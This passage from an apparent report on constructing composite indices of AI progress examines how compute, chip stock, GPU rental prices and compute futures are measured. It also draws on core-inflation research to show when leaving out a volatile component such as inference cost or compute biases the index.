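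The units may matter more. Epoch AI looks for the lowest cost of reaching a given score across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A newer model can often reach an old score with very little reasoning, which cuts the cost per question even if the price per token stays the same. Zhu measures price per token, which doesn't fall when a model uses fewer tokens. Zhu also requires a model to do well across many benchmarks, while Epoch AI requires a high score on one, which a cheap model can reach if it is unusually good at chess or multiple-choice science questions. An index that changed only one of these choices at a time, on the same models and months, would show how much each contributes.

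The choice of price index can matter more to a composite than the choice of weights. If the price component has a weight of one half, Zhu's matched-model rate would add 0.035 a year to the composite's log growth, or about 4%. Zhu's hedonic rate would add 0.26, or 29%, and Epoch AI's frontier rate would add 1.28, which multiplies the index by 3.6 every year. Readers therefore need to know which price index a composite uses, not only that it "includes inference cost".

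## Measuring compute and its rental price

The price indices in the previous section track what buyers pay for AI. A composite may also include compute, but people use that word for three quantities that behave very differently: the amount of arithmetic used to train one model, the world's stock of chips, and the price of renting a chip for an hour.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. By mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. An H100 chip can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice, the run needed about 350 million chip-hours, or 100,000 H100s for 145 days. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips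 had the capacity of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. That stock could have finished the run in about a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $0.7 billion in rent. If rents rise 40%, the same run costs almost $1 billion, even though its compute and the world's stock of chips are unchanged.

| Quantity | What it counts | How people know it | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
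| Training compute | Operations that went into one model | Mostly estimates from the number of chips, the training time or the model's size | After the model's release |
| Chip stock | Capacity of all AI chips sold so far | Estimates from financial reports and analysts | Several months |
| Rental price | Dollars per chip-hour | Advertised prices are public, but most contracts are private | An hour to a day |

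The estimates are accurate enough to show long-term trends. A researcher who assumes that chips ran at 40% of their peak when they actually ran at 50% underestimates compute by 20%. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), so that error amounts to about seven weeks of growth. The same error would matter much more in an index that reports monthly changes.

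The stock estimate counts chips sold, whether or not they are running, so a chip waiting for a data center to get power counts in full. The estimate also comes out late. Epoch AI published its growth figure for the year to the second quarter of 2026 on 18 November, four and a half months after the quarter ended.

### Making different chips comparable

Counting chips is a poor way to measure capacity, because new chips do more than old ones. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per TPU. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of one H100.

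A chip's peak arithmetic speed is higher for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones, so two estimates of the same stock of chips can differ if they use different precisions. Peak speed also doesn't account for the chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which often limit how much AI work it can do.

H100-equivalents count a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory, which can limit how many AI agents the chip serves. An agent working on a long task has to keep its earlier work available, and the chip holds a processed copy of that work in memory. Suppose a chip can do the arithmetic for 100 agents at once but has memory for only 20. Doubling its arithmetic speed would double its H100-equivalents, but it could still serve only 20 agents. With twice the memory instead, it could serve 40 without any change in its H100-equivalents.

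*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI) to deal with this problem. The IPI estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, communication speed between chips, and support for low-precision numbers. On this measure, one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit arithmetic.

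The IPI is calculated from hardware specifications and does not account for how well software uses the hardware. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput. The IPI overstates growth if older chips, whose software has had longer to mature, get closer to their calculated throughput. If every chip fell short by half, growth rates would be unaffected.

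Measuring finished systems avoids this. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system and counts how many agents it can serve per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and response time. The result reflects the software as well as the hardware, but someone has to test each system, so the method is hard to apply to the world's whole stock of compute.

### How the unit changes the trend

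The 4.6-fold yearly growth in agentic capacity mentioned earlier (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) is based on the IPI. Plain arithmetic capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold by a year earlier.

Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that includes the B200 and GB300. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied half of the stock's peak arithmetic but 73% of its agentic capacity, so they provided about $0.73/0.27 = 2.7$ times as much agentic capacity per operation as all other chips. The stock's agentic capacity per operation therefore rose as Blackwell's share increased.

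Other choices of unit and period give other rates, all from Epoch AI's data:

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | In logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.61 |
| Chip stock, agentic capacity | Year to Q2 2026 | 4.6-fold | 1.53 |
| Memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped | Multi-year trend | 4.1-fold | 1.41 |
| Chip stock, operations | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 1.19 |
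| Chip stock, 8-bit operations | Year to Q2 2026 | 2.6-fold | 0.96 |
| Chips sold each quarter, operations | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |

If compute has a weight of one third in a composite, switching from 8-bit operations to agentic capacity adds 0.19 a year to the index's log growth, or about 21%. Operations are probably the better measure of how much training developers can do, and the IPI is the better measure of how many agents the world can run. The IPI's workload has very long contexts, so the trend for short chatbot questions could be quite different.

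Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, is a simple alternative to the IPI that can miss whole chip designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that data on high-bandwidth memory, a separate component next to the processor, show zero for chips that build their memory into the processor. One of these chips, Groq's LPU, moves data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

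The stock and the quarterly sales also grow at different rates for a purely arithmetical reason. If $K_t$ is the stock at the end of year $t$ and $S_t$ is that year's sales, then

$$\frac{K_t}{K_{t-1}} = 1 + \frac{S_t}{K_{t-1}}.$$

After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales do, and then its growth slows towards that of sales. Sales surged in 2023 and have grown more slowly since, which explains why growth in the stock of operations has slowed from the average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 that Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

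Agentic capacity should slow in the same way. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as chips sold a year earlier. If yearly sales keep growing 3.3-fold, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold next year, down from 4.6-fold. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown because the move from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. The next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, raises capacity per chip about 2.2-fold. Readers could easily mistake a slowdown in the index in 2027 for a fall in demand or investment.

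### How a rental index works

Most large buyers rent chips through private deals. The *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes the market as fragmented, with prices that vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. An index maker has to decide which of these prices to follow and how to make them comparable.

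CF Benchmarks, a British index company, has written out its rules in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that its oversight body has not yet approved. The index follows the on-demand price of one H100, meaning the advertised price for renting it immediately with no commitment. It covers 15 smaller cloud companies and marketplaces and leaves out the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies. Every hour, CF Benchmarks collects the quotes, converts multi-chip offers to a price per chip, removes duplicates and calculates

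$$\text{index}_t = \sum_p s_{p,t}\, a_{p,t}.$$

Here $a_{p,t}$ is the average quote from provider $p$, and $s_{p,t}$ is that provider's share of all quotes, capped at 25%. Any excess goes to the other providers in proportion to their number of quotes.

The cap matters a lot when one marketplace has most of the listings. Suppose a marketplace has 60 listings at $2 and five other providers have eight each at $3. The index would be $2.40 without the cap and $2.75 with it. If customers then rent 50 of the marketplace's chips, only 10 of its listings remain. Both versions of the index are now $2.80, a rise of 17% without the cap and 2% with it, even though no price has changed.

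The outlier rules are meant to remove errors without smoothing the index over time. CF Benchmarks drops a provider if its average price moves more than 33% from its last accepted value or is more than 60% away from the median provider's. The provider returns once its price is within 30% of the median. If fewer than five providers remain, the index repeats its last value.

These rules work well for typing errors but less well when a provider leaves its price unchanged for months and then raises it 40% in one step, from $2.00 to $2.80. With the median at $2.00, the index excludes that provider until the others have raised their prices too, so it misses the first part of a real increase. If 11 of the 15 providers raised their prices this way in the same hour, the index would not move at all. A gradual rise would pass through the filter.

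CF Benchmarks doesn't adjust for region. It counts a provider's quotes from different regions as separate quotes, so a shift towards cheaper regions lowers the index. With enough data, an index maker could run a hedonic regression like those in the previous section, with region, cluster size and contract length in place of capability.

### Comparing the index makers

CME Group, an exchange company, plans to base futures on Silicon Data's indices, which it describes as daily benchmarks of on-demand rental rates (CME Group, 2026). Silicon Data collects prices from cloud companies, hyperscalers, data centers and the private rental market, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. S&P Global Energy launched its 16 Platts assessments in December 2026, one for each combination of four chips, two types of service and two units. One type of service is interruptible, which means the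 seller can take the chip back.

| | Silicon Data | CF Benchmarks (draft) | S&P Global Energy (Platts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | H100, A100, B200, AMD's MI300X and others | H100 | H100, H200, B200, B300 |
| Service | On-demand | On-demand | On-demand and interruptible |
| Sellers | Cloud companies including hyperscalers, data centers, private market | 15 smaller clouds and marketplaces | Publicly available services in the United States |
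| Unit | Chip-hour | Chip-hour | Chip-hour and million output tokens |
| Frequency | Daily | Hourly | Daily |

A fourth competitor, Ornn, plans to launch futures with Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's main rival, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's memo *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026).

Differences like these can produce very different figures for the same chip. Suppose hyperscalers charge $4 an hour for an H100 and smaller clouds charge $2, and the smaller clouds raise their price 40% to $2.80. An index of smaller clouds rises 40%. An index that gives both groups equal weight goes from $3.00 to $3.40, a rise of 13%.

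Contracts also delay changes in the average price that customers pay. If every customer signs a one-year contract and the signing dates are spread evenly, a 40% rise in the price of new contracts raises that average by only 20% after six months. An on-demand index would show such a rise much sooner, but it covers a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the market. An index of the cost of running AI should ideally use what customers pay, while an early-warning index should use new contracts or on-demand prices.

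An index of H100 rents is a matched-model index, so it misses the better value of newer chips. On the IPI, a GB300 that rents for four times as much as an H200 costs half as much per agent. Platts' token unit, the cost per million tokens, reflects such improvements because it is a chip's hourly rent divided by the millions of tokens the chip produces in an hour. However, this cost depends on which model runs on the chip and how well the software works, so it needs more assumptions than a rent does.

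### Rental prices in 2026

Early in the year, the price of compute stopped following its earlier downward trend. Todd saw it rise 30% (0.26 in logs) over four months. At its earlier rate of decline, it would have fallen about 11% (0.12 in logs) over the same period, so it ended 46% above the trend (0.38 in logs).

The 40% rise in H100 rents that SemiAnalysis reports may be consistent with Todd's figure. If a rent falls from $2.00 to $1.80 and then climbs to $2.52, it has risen 40% from its low and 26% from its starting price. Anyone quoting a rise in rents should give the first and last dates, the type of contract and the sellers covered.

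The rise in H100 rents is surprising because the chip is old. By January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 accounted for most of it. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, which is probably much of why rents used to fall. But an old chip can still gain value when there are too few new ones to meet demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Rents can therefore rise even while the stock of compute grows rapidly.

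In a composite, the two push in opposite directions. Under the sign convention used here, a 40% rise in rents subtracts 0.34 from the compute part of the index, while a year's growth in agentic capacity adds 1.53. ("How a shock to one component moves the whole index" follows the rise into AI prices.)

### Compute futures have not started trading

A futures market would help an index builder judge whether the rise will last, because futures prices reflect the rents traders expect. CME planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on 5 October 2026. Each contract would be worth a month's rent and settle in cash, and traders could take positions up to three years ahead.

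The CFTC extended its review of CME's compute futures in September, and in November CME agreed to a further 60 days, according to the Chinese news report *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (金融界, 2026). Trading will therefore start in early 2027 at the earliest. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product.

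The regulator's main worry is manipulation, which should also concern index builders. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the AI startup Compute Desk, told the CFTC that people are likely to manipulate indices of on-demand and short-term rental prices, because the samples are small and moving the price is cheap. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. The incentive to manipulate an index would grow once large futures positions depended on it.

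Until trading starts, the nearest substitute is Silicon Data's forward curves, which give prices for renting an H100, A100 or B200 up to 36 months ahead. They are useful as a second check on whether a rise in rents will reverse, but they are not yet supported by exchange trading.

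## Deciding whether a volatile component should be left out

Nobody yet knows whether the 2026 rise in chip rents will last, so dropping rents from an index may remove a temporary spike or hide a lasting increase. American economists had the same problem with food and oil prices in the 1970s. They mostly excluded both and have argued about it ever since.

### How economists came to leave out food and energy

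In 1973 and 1974 food and oil became scarce and US inflation jumped. Gordon (1975), in *Alternative Responses of Policy to External Supply Shocks*, split that inflation into an underlying "hard-core" rate inherited from the 1960s and four temporary "bubbles": a shortfall of farm goods, the oil cartel's production cuts, the end of price controls and the devaluations of the dollar. These events may have raised the price level permanently, but a one-time rise in prices raises the inflation rate only while it is happening. If oil doubles in price and stays there, the price index remains higher, but inflation soon returns to its old rate.

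Government statistics soon reflected the same idea. In February 1975, staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, began regularly including inflation without food and energy in their forecasts, according to economists at the Kansas City Fed, one of its regional banks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a core consumer price index for December 1975, according to *Comparing Two Measures of Core Inflation* (Luciani and Trezzi, 2019).

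A less flattering account of core inflation's origin comes from Financial Advisor's *The Ghost of Arthur Burns*, in which a former Fed staff member recalls Burns, then the Fed's chair, ordering the staff to take food out of the price index, although it made up a quarter of the basket. Burns went on to exclude other items. By 1980, according to Money and Banking's *Measuring inflation*, analysts routinely removed food, energy and some housing items, which were the ones that had risen more than average. Removing the highest numbers always lowers an average, so a builder should fix the rule for exclusion before knowing which way it will move the result.

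Economists also objected to Gordon's reasoning in the discussion printed with the paper. William Poole pointed out that the prices of primary products such as grain and metals had normally risen first in serious inflations since the 19th century, so they could be an early sign of a general rise in prices. Michael Wachter noted that farm goods had just had three shortages in a row. A series of shortages can amount to a trend, even if each one looks like a special case.

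The historical case for core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, is still fairly strong. In *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, Blinder and Rudd (2008) defended the view that food and energy shocks caused most of the two inflation spikes of the 1970s, and found that the underlying inflation rate rose far less.

### What core inflation estimates

Core inflation is an estimate of the trend in inflation, not of the cost of living. Luciani and Trezzi judged it by three criteria: whether it has the same long-run average as headline inflation with less volatility, whether it predicts future headline inflation, and whether later revisions are small. Their results for the first criterion, using the PCE price index, were:

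| Period | Headline: average (standard deviation) | Without food and energy | Dallas Fed trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1995 | 4.8% (3.2) | 4.8% (2.5) | 4.5% (2.1) |
| 1995 to 2018 | 1.8% (2.3) | 1.7% (1.0) | 2.0% (0.6) |

The standard deviations are for monthly inflation at an annual rate. Leaving out food and energy removed more than half the volatility in the later period but changed the average by only 0.1 points. This worked because food and energy prices happened to rise at about the same average rate as other prices, and there is no reason to expect the same of other volatile components.

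The trimmed mean, explained below, was steadier but ran about a quarter of a point below headline inflation in the first period and a quarter of a point above it in the second. Its revisions were also smaller, averaging 0.12 points compared with 0.19 for the index without food and energy.

The choice of measure still matters a great deal to policy. Fortune's *Kevin Warsh's first big press conference shines a spotlight on confusion* (2026) reports that US inflation in July 2026 was either 3.7% or 2.2%, depending on which of the Fed's numbers you used.

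### Alternatives to a fixed exclusion list

A fixed list of excluded components goes out of date. The Kansas City Fed economists found that since 1990 the price of food eaten at home has been no more volatile than many goods that core inflation includes, and that adding it back does not worsen forecasts of headline inflation. Verbrugge (2021), in *Is It Time to Reassess the Focal Role of Core PCE Inflation?*, ranked the components of the PCE index by volatility times weight. Gasoline came first by a wide margin, but core inflation keeps all of the next eleven, including financial service charges and air travel.

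Excluding a fixed list of components also leaves the index exposed to unexpected swings in the rest. After the attacks of September 2001, the PCE price of life insurance fell 55% in one month and rose 121% the next, and core inflation swung with it. Dropping components increases the effect of such swings, because the weights of the remaining components rise.

The alternatives use the data to choose which components to damp. In a price index with five items, for example, persistence is the share of an unusual change in an item's inflation that carries over into the following year.

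| Item | Share of spending | Price rise this year | Usual standard deviation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 30% | 4% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Services | 30% | 3% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Food | 20% | 5% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Other goods | 10% | 1% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0 |

The same year's data then give six different inflation rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Average by spending share | 5.2% |
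| Without food and energy | Average of housing, services and other goods | 3.1% |
| Weighted median | Price rise at the midpoint of spending | 4.0% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the lowest and highest 10% of spending, average the rest | 3.9% |
| Inverse-variance weights | Spending share divided by variance | 3.5% |
| Persistence weights | Spending share times persistence | 3.7% |

The weighted median is the price rise at the midpoint of spending when items are sorted by price rise. Other goods and services together account for 40% of spending, and adding housing brings the total to 70%, so the median is housing's 4% rise. This year the trimmed mean removes other goods and energy but keeps food, because a 5% rise isn't extreme. It could remove different items next year.

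In *Measuring Core Inflation* (1994), Bryan and Cecchetti proposed the median and the trimmed mean as estimates of core inflation. They compared both with the price index without food and energy and found that the median forecast future inflation most accurately. In *Efficient Inflation Estimation*, Bryan, Cecchetti and Wiggins later found that the best trim for consumer prices was 9% from each end. That trimmed mean estimated a long-run moving average of inflation nearly 23% more efficiently than the ordinary mean.

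The usual objection to trimming is that an outlier may be the start of a trend. EconSnapshot's *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (2026) answers with what it calls Michael Bryan's first rule, that every price is idiosyncratic, so an extreme change in one price mostly reflects events in that market. This assumption is probably good for most of the 178 components that the Dallas Fed sorts each month, but it is much worse for an index with five components, where a single one can have 30% of the weight.

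Trimming also misleads when the extremes are lopsided. Mena (2026), in *Inflation is the worst in three years*, reported that in April 2026 the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean showed inflation of 2.3%, while headline PCE inflation was 3.8%. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, prefers trimmed measures, but Lorie Logan, who runs the Dallas Fed, warned against relying heavily on the low reading because a change in the mix of price increases and decreases was pushing it down.

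Weighting by inverse variance keeps every item in the index but cuts energy's weight from 10% to about 0.15%. Weighting by persistence removes energy entirely in this example because none of its unusual changes last.

Both schemes can give too little weight to a component with a steady trend. Suppose a price falls 40% a year on average, with large random movements around that average that don't carry over from one year to the next. The annual changes have high variance and zero persistence around their average, so both schemes would give the price almost no weight, even though the average decline continues year after year.

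### A model of the common trend

James Stock and Mark Watson (2016), in *Core Inflation and Trend Inflation*, let the weights change as the data change. They modelled inflation in 17 components of the PCE index. In simplified form, inflation in component $k$ is

$$\pi_{k,t} = a_{k,t}\,\tau_t + \tau_{k,t} + e_{k,t}.$$

Here $\tau_t$ is a trend that all the components share, $a_{k,t}$ is how strongly component $k$ follows it, $\tau_{k,t}$ is the component's own trend, and $e_{k,t}$ is a movement that doesn't last. (The full model also has temporary shocks that hit many components at once.) The estimated trend in headline inflation adds up both kinds of trend, using spending shares:

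$$\text{trend}_t = \sum_k w_{k,t}\,\big(a_{k,t}\,\tau_t + \tau_{k,t}\big).$$

A component influences the trend estimate more when its recent movements have been persistent, shared with other components and small in their temporary part. If food prices become less volatile, the model gives them more weight without anyone having to edit an exclusion list. In Stock and Watson's estimates, energy prices carried almost no information about the trend, while food prices carried some. Verbrugge lists their paper among several that argue for updating the exclusion list, often because food has become less volatile while items outside food and energy remain volatile.

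If a component has a strong trend of its own, $\tau_{k,t}$, fixed exclusion removes that trend along with the noise, $e_{k,t}$. Stock and Watson's method tries to remove only the noise, so a lasting fall in one price stays in the estimate in proportion to spending.

*Constructing and Evaluating core inflation measures* (2019) tested a related approach on the same 17 components. Weighting each component by how closely it follows the common movement predicted headline inflation better than the other weighting methods tested. However, such models need long histories. Stock and Watson had decades of data, in which many shocks came and went. With only three years of prices, an index builder's results would mostly reflect the model's assumptions.

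### Bullard's attack and the replies

In *Measuring Inflation: The Core Is Rotten* (2011), James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, urged the Fed to drop its emphasis on core inflation and disputed four arguments for that emphasis.

Defenders of core inflation say that headline inflation is too volatile to guide policy. Bullard replied that policymakers can adjust how strongly they react to a volatile index, or smooth it by using changes over a full year, without having to "dismiss troublesome prices".

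They also say that core predicts headline inflation. Bullard thought the evidence for this was mixed. He thought the test was a poor one anyway, because a serious forecast would also use data on expected inflation and the wider economy. He had seen no convincing evidence that core adds anything to those data.

The argument about relative prices is the most relevant one for an index of AI progress. Defenders of core inflation say that a rise in energy prices is a one-time change in the price of energy relative to other goods, so it should soon drop out of inflation. Bullard replied that a household on a fixed budget that spends more on energy has less to spend on everything else, which pushes other prices down. An index without energy would then follow only the prices under downward pressure. He added that relative prices can move in one direction for decades. His examples were medical care,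 whose price had long risen faster than average, and computing, whose price per unit of power had fallen more or less continuously.

The remaining argument comes from economic theory. Kosuke Aoki's *Optimal Monetary Policy Responses to Relative-Price Changes* (2001) models an economy with one sector where prices adjust instantly and another where they are sticky, meaning that firms change them only occasionally. During general inflation, some firms in the sticky sector have raised their prices and others haven't yet, so similar goods sell at different prices and people buy the wrong mix. The flexible sector doesn't have this problem, so the best policy in the model is to keep sticky prices stable and let flexible ones, such as energy prices, move freely. Bullard called this line of research interesting but not ready for use, and noted that people who use core inflation have a different division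 in mind.

Aoki's argument about which prices a central bank should stabilise is the best reason for a central bank to care about core inflation. It doesn't help much in building an index of AI progress, because the index builder isn't trying to stabilise anything.

The Capital Spectator's *Is The Core Inflation Concept Rotten?* overstated the evidence for core inflation when it said that years of research had found it a better predictor of medium- and long-run headline inflation. One of the studies it cited was by Robert Rich and Charles Steindel, who wrote in 2007 that they could find no compelling analytical reason to concentrate on an index without food and energy, as *Tracking Trend Inflation* quotes them. *Core versus headline inflation again* (2011), from Bullard's own bank, concluded that neither measure predicts medium-term inflation reliably enough to be much use to policymakers.

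Verbrugge accepts some of Bullard's criticism but draws a different conclusion. The items that core excludes have persistent trends as well as temporary shocks, so excluding them causes a bias that changes over time. Gasoline is the third-largest source of volatility in PCE inflation even when measured over five years, which means many of its shocks last. Verbrugge recommends replacing core with the median or the trimmed mean and correcting their biases, rather than going back to headline.

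### How far exclusion misstates growth

The size of the bias is easy to work out. Let the volatile component have weight $w$ and trend growth $m$, and let the other components grow at $n$ on average. For a geometric index with fixed weights,

$$\text{headline growth} = w\,m + (1-w)\,n, \qquad \text{core growth} = n,$$

so

$$\text{headline growth} - \text{core growth} = w\,(m - n).$$

For example, suppose a volatile component has a weight of 0.3 and a log trend of 0.51 a year, the rate at which Zhu found AI prices falling at constant quality. If the rest of the index has a log trend of 0.20, headline growth is $0.3 \times 0.51 + 0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.293$, or 34% a year, and core growth is 0.20, or 22%. If both indexes start at 100, after three years the headline index is at 241 and the core index at 182.

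The bias from leaving out a component depends on its weight and on how much faster or slower it grows than the rest, not on its volatility. Food and energy prices swung widely between 1977 and 2018, but leaving them out caused little bias because their trend roughly matched that of the other components. Leaving out a smooth component can cause a large bias if it has a large weight and its growth rate is very different from the rest.

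The formula applies only when headline growth is the target, so it can't be used for a price component in an index that isn't meant to cover cost. It also treats $m$ and $n$ as constant, but the bias will differ from period to period if a component's trend changes.

### The window over which exclusion helps

Keeping the component also introduces error, because its random movements get into the measured growth rate. Whether this error is larger than the error from leaving the component out depends on how long a period the index covers.

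Suppose the log level of the volatile component is a random walk with drift: each year it grows by $m$ plus a random shock with standard deviation $s$, independent of earlier shocks. This fits Gordon's description of a bubble, since each shock changes the level permanently but affects growth only once. Suppose also that the noise in the other components is negligible. Over a window of $T$ years, the component's average growth misses $m$ by a random error with variance $s^2/T$. The expected squared errors in estimating headline trend growth are then

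$$\text{keep: } \frac{w^2 s^2}{T}, \qquad \text{exclude: } w^2 (m-n)^2.$$

Excluding the component gives the smaller error only if

$$T < \frac{s^2}{(m-n)^2}.$$

The weight cancels out. With $s = 0.5$, $m = 0.51$ and $n = 0.20$, the limit is $0.25/0.0961$, or about 2.6 years. The component therefore improves an index of growth over five years but worsens one of monthly or yearly growth.

The same calculation explains why leaving out energy has worked fairly well for inflation. Kansas City Fed economists report that energy prices rose 3% a year on average between 1990 and 2019 and varied by 11 points around that average. Core inflation averaged about 1.7% over a similar period, a gap of 1.3 points, so the limit is very roughly $(11/1.3)^2$, or about 70 years. The gap was so small relative to energy's volatility that the bias hardly mattered over any window a policymaker would use.

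A builder doesn't have to choose between the full weight and none. If the component keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its weight and the others take up the rest, the expected squared error is

$$w^2\left[(1-\lambda)^2 (m-n)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{T}\right],$$

and the best fraction is $\lambda = T/(T + T^*)$, where $T^*$ is the 2.6-year limit. In the example, the typical errors (the square roots of the expected squared errors, in logs per year) are:

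| Window | Keep the full weight of 0.30 | Exclude | Best weight | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.52 | 0.093 | 0.01 | 0.092 |
| 1 year | 0.15 | 0.093 | 0.08 | 0.079 |
| 2.6 years | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.15 | 0.066 |
| 5 years | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.20 | 0.054 |

Partial weights always do at least as well, but the builder needs a reasonable guess at $m - n$ and $s$ to set them.

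The 2.6-year limit depends on the assumptions, and most plausible changes to them would shorten it. If shocks reverse completely instead of lasting, their effect on average growth shrinks faster as the window gets longer. With the same one-year volatility, the limit is then $s/|m-n|$, or 1.6 years. The limit gets longer if shocks to growth tend to continue in the same direction.

Noise in the other components matters more than you might expect, because excluding one component raises the weight on the rest. Suppose their combined growth has its own independent yearly noise with standard deviation $u$. The condition becomes

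$$T < \frac{s^2 - u^2\,(2-w)/w}{(m-n)^2}.$$

With $w = 0.3$, noise of $u = 0.1$ lowers the limit from 2.6 to 2.0 years, and $u = 0.2$ lowers it to about three months. When $u$ is above about 0.21, excluding the component is worse over every window, even though the excluded component is more than twice as volatile as the rest. A builder should therefore measure the noise in the remaining components before assuming that a core index is steadier.

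Nobody knows $m$ in advance, either. At the 2.6-year limit, the standard error of the component's estimated trend equals the gap $m - n$. The gap would reach two standard errors only after four times as long, or more than ten years. So in this example, excluding the component starts to do harm about eight years before a standard significance test would detect the difference in trends. When the series is short, failing to find a significant difference is a weak reason to exclude a component.

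### Tests for a volatile component

Suppose headline growth is 0.40 this year and core growth is 0.20. If both are 0.20 next year, the volatile component's movement was temporary and core was the better guide. If both are 0.40, the volatile component moved first and the others followed, as Poole worried. If they stay at 0.40 and 0.20, the component has a different trend and leaving it out causes a lasting bias. The builder therefore needs to know whether the gap closes and, if so, which growth rate moves.

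With enough data, two regressions answer both questions. Let $H_t$ be headline growth and $C_t$ core growth in period $t$, and let $h$ be the number of periods ahead:

$$H_{t+h} - H_t = a + b\,(H_t - C_t), \qquad C_{t+h} - C_t = c + d\,(H_t - C_t).$$

If $b$ is close to $-1$ and $d$ is close to 0, headline growth returns to core growth. If $b$ is close to 0 and $d$ is close to 1, core growth catches up with headline growth. In the United States, shocks to headline inflation fed into most measures of core inflation more before 1980 than they have since.

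If the volatile component has a steady trend plus random shocks, $b$ is $-1$ and $d$ is 0, just as when core is a perfect guide. But $a$ equals $w(m-n)$, or 0.093 in the example, because headline growth returns to a point above core. A builder who checked only $b$ and $d$ would therefore approve an exclusion that understates growth every year.

The test can also compare two ways of reducing the volatility of the same index. Dolmas and Koenig report in *Which core to believe?* that inflation without food and energy slowed sharply twice after 2014 and then reversed, closing the gap with the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean, which had correctly indicated that both slowdowns were temporary.

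The other test is how well each measure forecasts. Luciani and Trezzi used past growth in each measure to predict headline inflation over the following 24 months, with only the data available at the time. Both the index without food and energy and the trimmed mean predicted it better than past headline inflation did, but the improvement had become minimal in recent years, and neither was clearly better than the other. Their 157 monthly forecasts overlap heavily, so they cover no more than about seven separate two-year periods.

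An index builder who repeats this test should add the average past gap between headline and core to the core forecast. Otherwise, a core index can forecast poorly just because its average differs from headline's, even if it tracks changes in the trend well. If the corrected core forecast is more accurate, the builder can use core growth to judge recent movements and add the average gap to recover the headline trend. Bullard's stricter test is whether core still improves a forecast that includes headline growth and other relevant data.

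Short series limit all of these tests. Three years of data contain only one two-year forecast period that starts after a year of history, and a builder can't estimate a forecast error from one observation. The builder then has to choose using the bias formula and a range of plausible values for $m$, $n$ and $s$, and should publish both versions of the index.

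## What happens to the AI trend without inference cost or compute

Inference cost and compute differ from food and energy because spending more on inference or compute also raises capability. Both can therefore move an index through its benchmark scores even when they are missing from its basket. A builder can ignore cost by leaving it out of the basket or by measuring capability without holding cost fixed. These two omissions usually cause errors in opposite directions.

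### Two ways of ignoring cost

Suppose the best score on some capability scale depends on the date and on the spending per task $x$:

$$c_t = a_t + b \log_{10} x_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the score developers can achieve at a fixed cost, and $b$ is the points gained by spending ten times as much. If $a_t$ rises by 6 points a year, $b$ is 5, and the best models cost ten times as much each year, the top score rises by 11 points a year, but a buyer with a fixed budget gains only 6. An index of top scores that doesn't hold cost fixed would show nearly twice that buyer's progress.

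Suppose a developer releases a model that matches last year's best score at a tenth of the cost, and nobody sets a new record. An index with no price component stays flat, although anyone who was happy with last year's performance now saves 90%.

Adding a price component to the basket fixes the flat index but not the inflated one, because the capability part still rises by 11 points. Measuring capability at a fixed budget fixes the inflated index and also reflects the price cut, since lower prices bring better models within the budget. An index that measures capability this way should leave out a separate price component, which would count the same gain twice.

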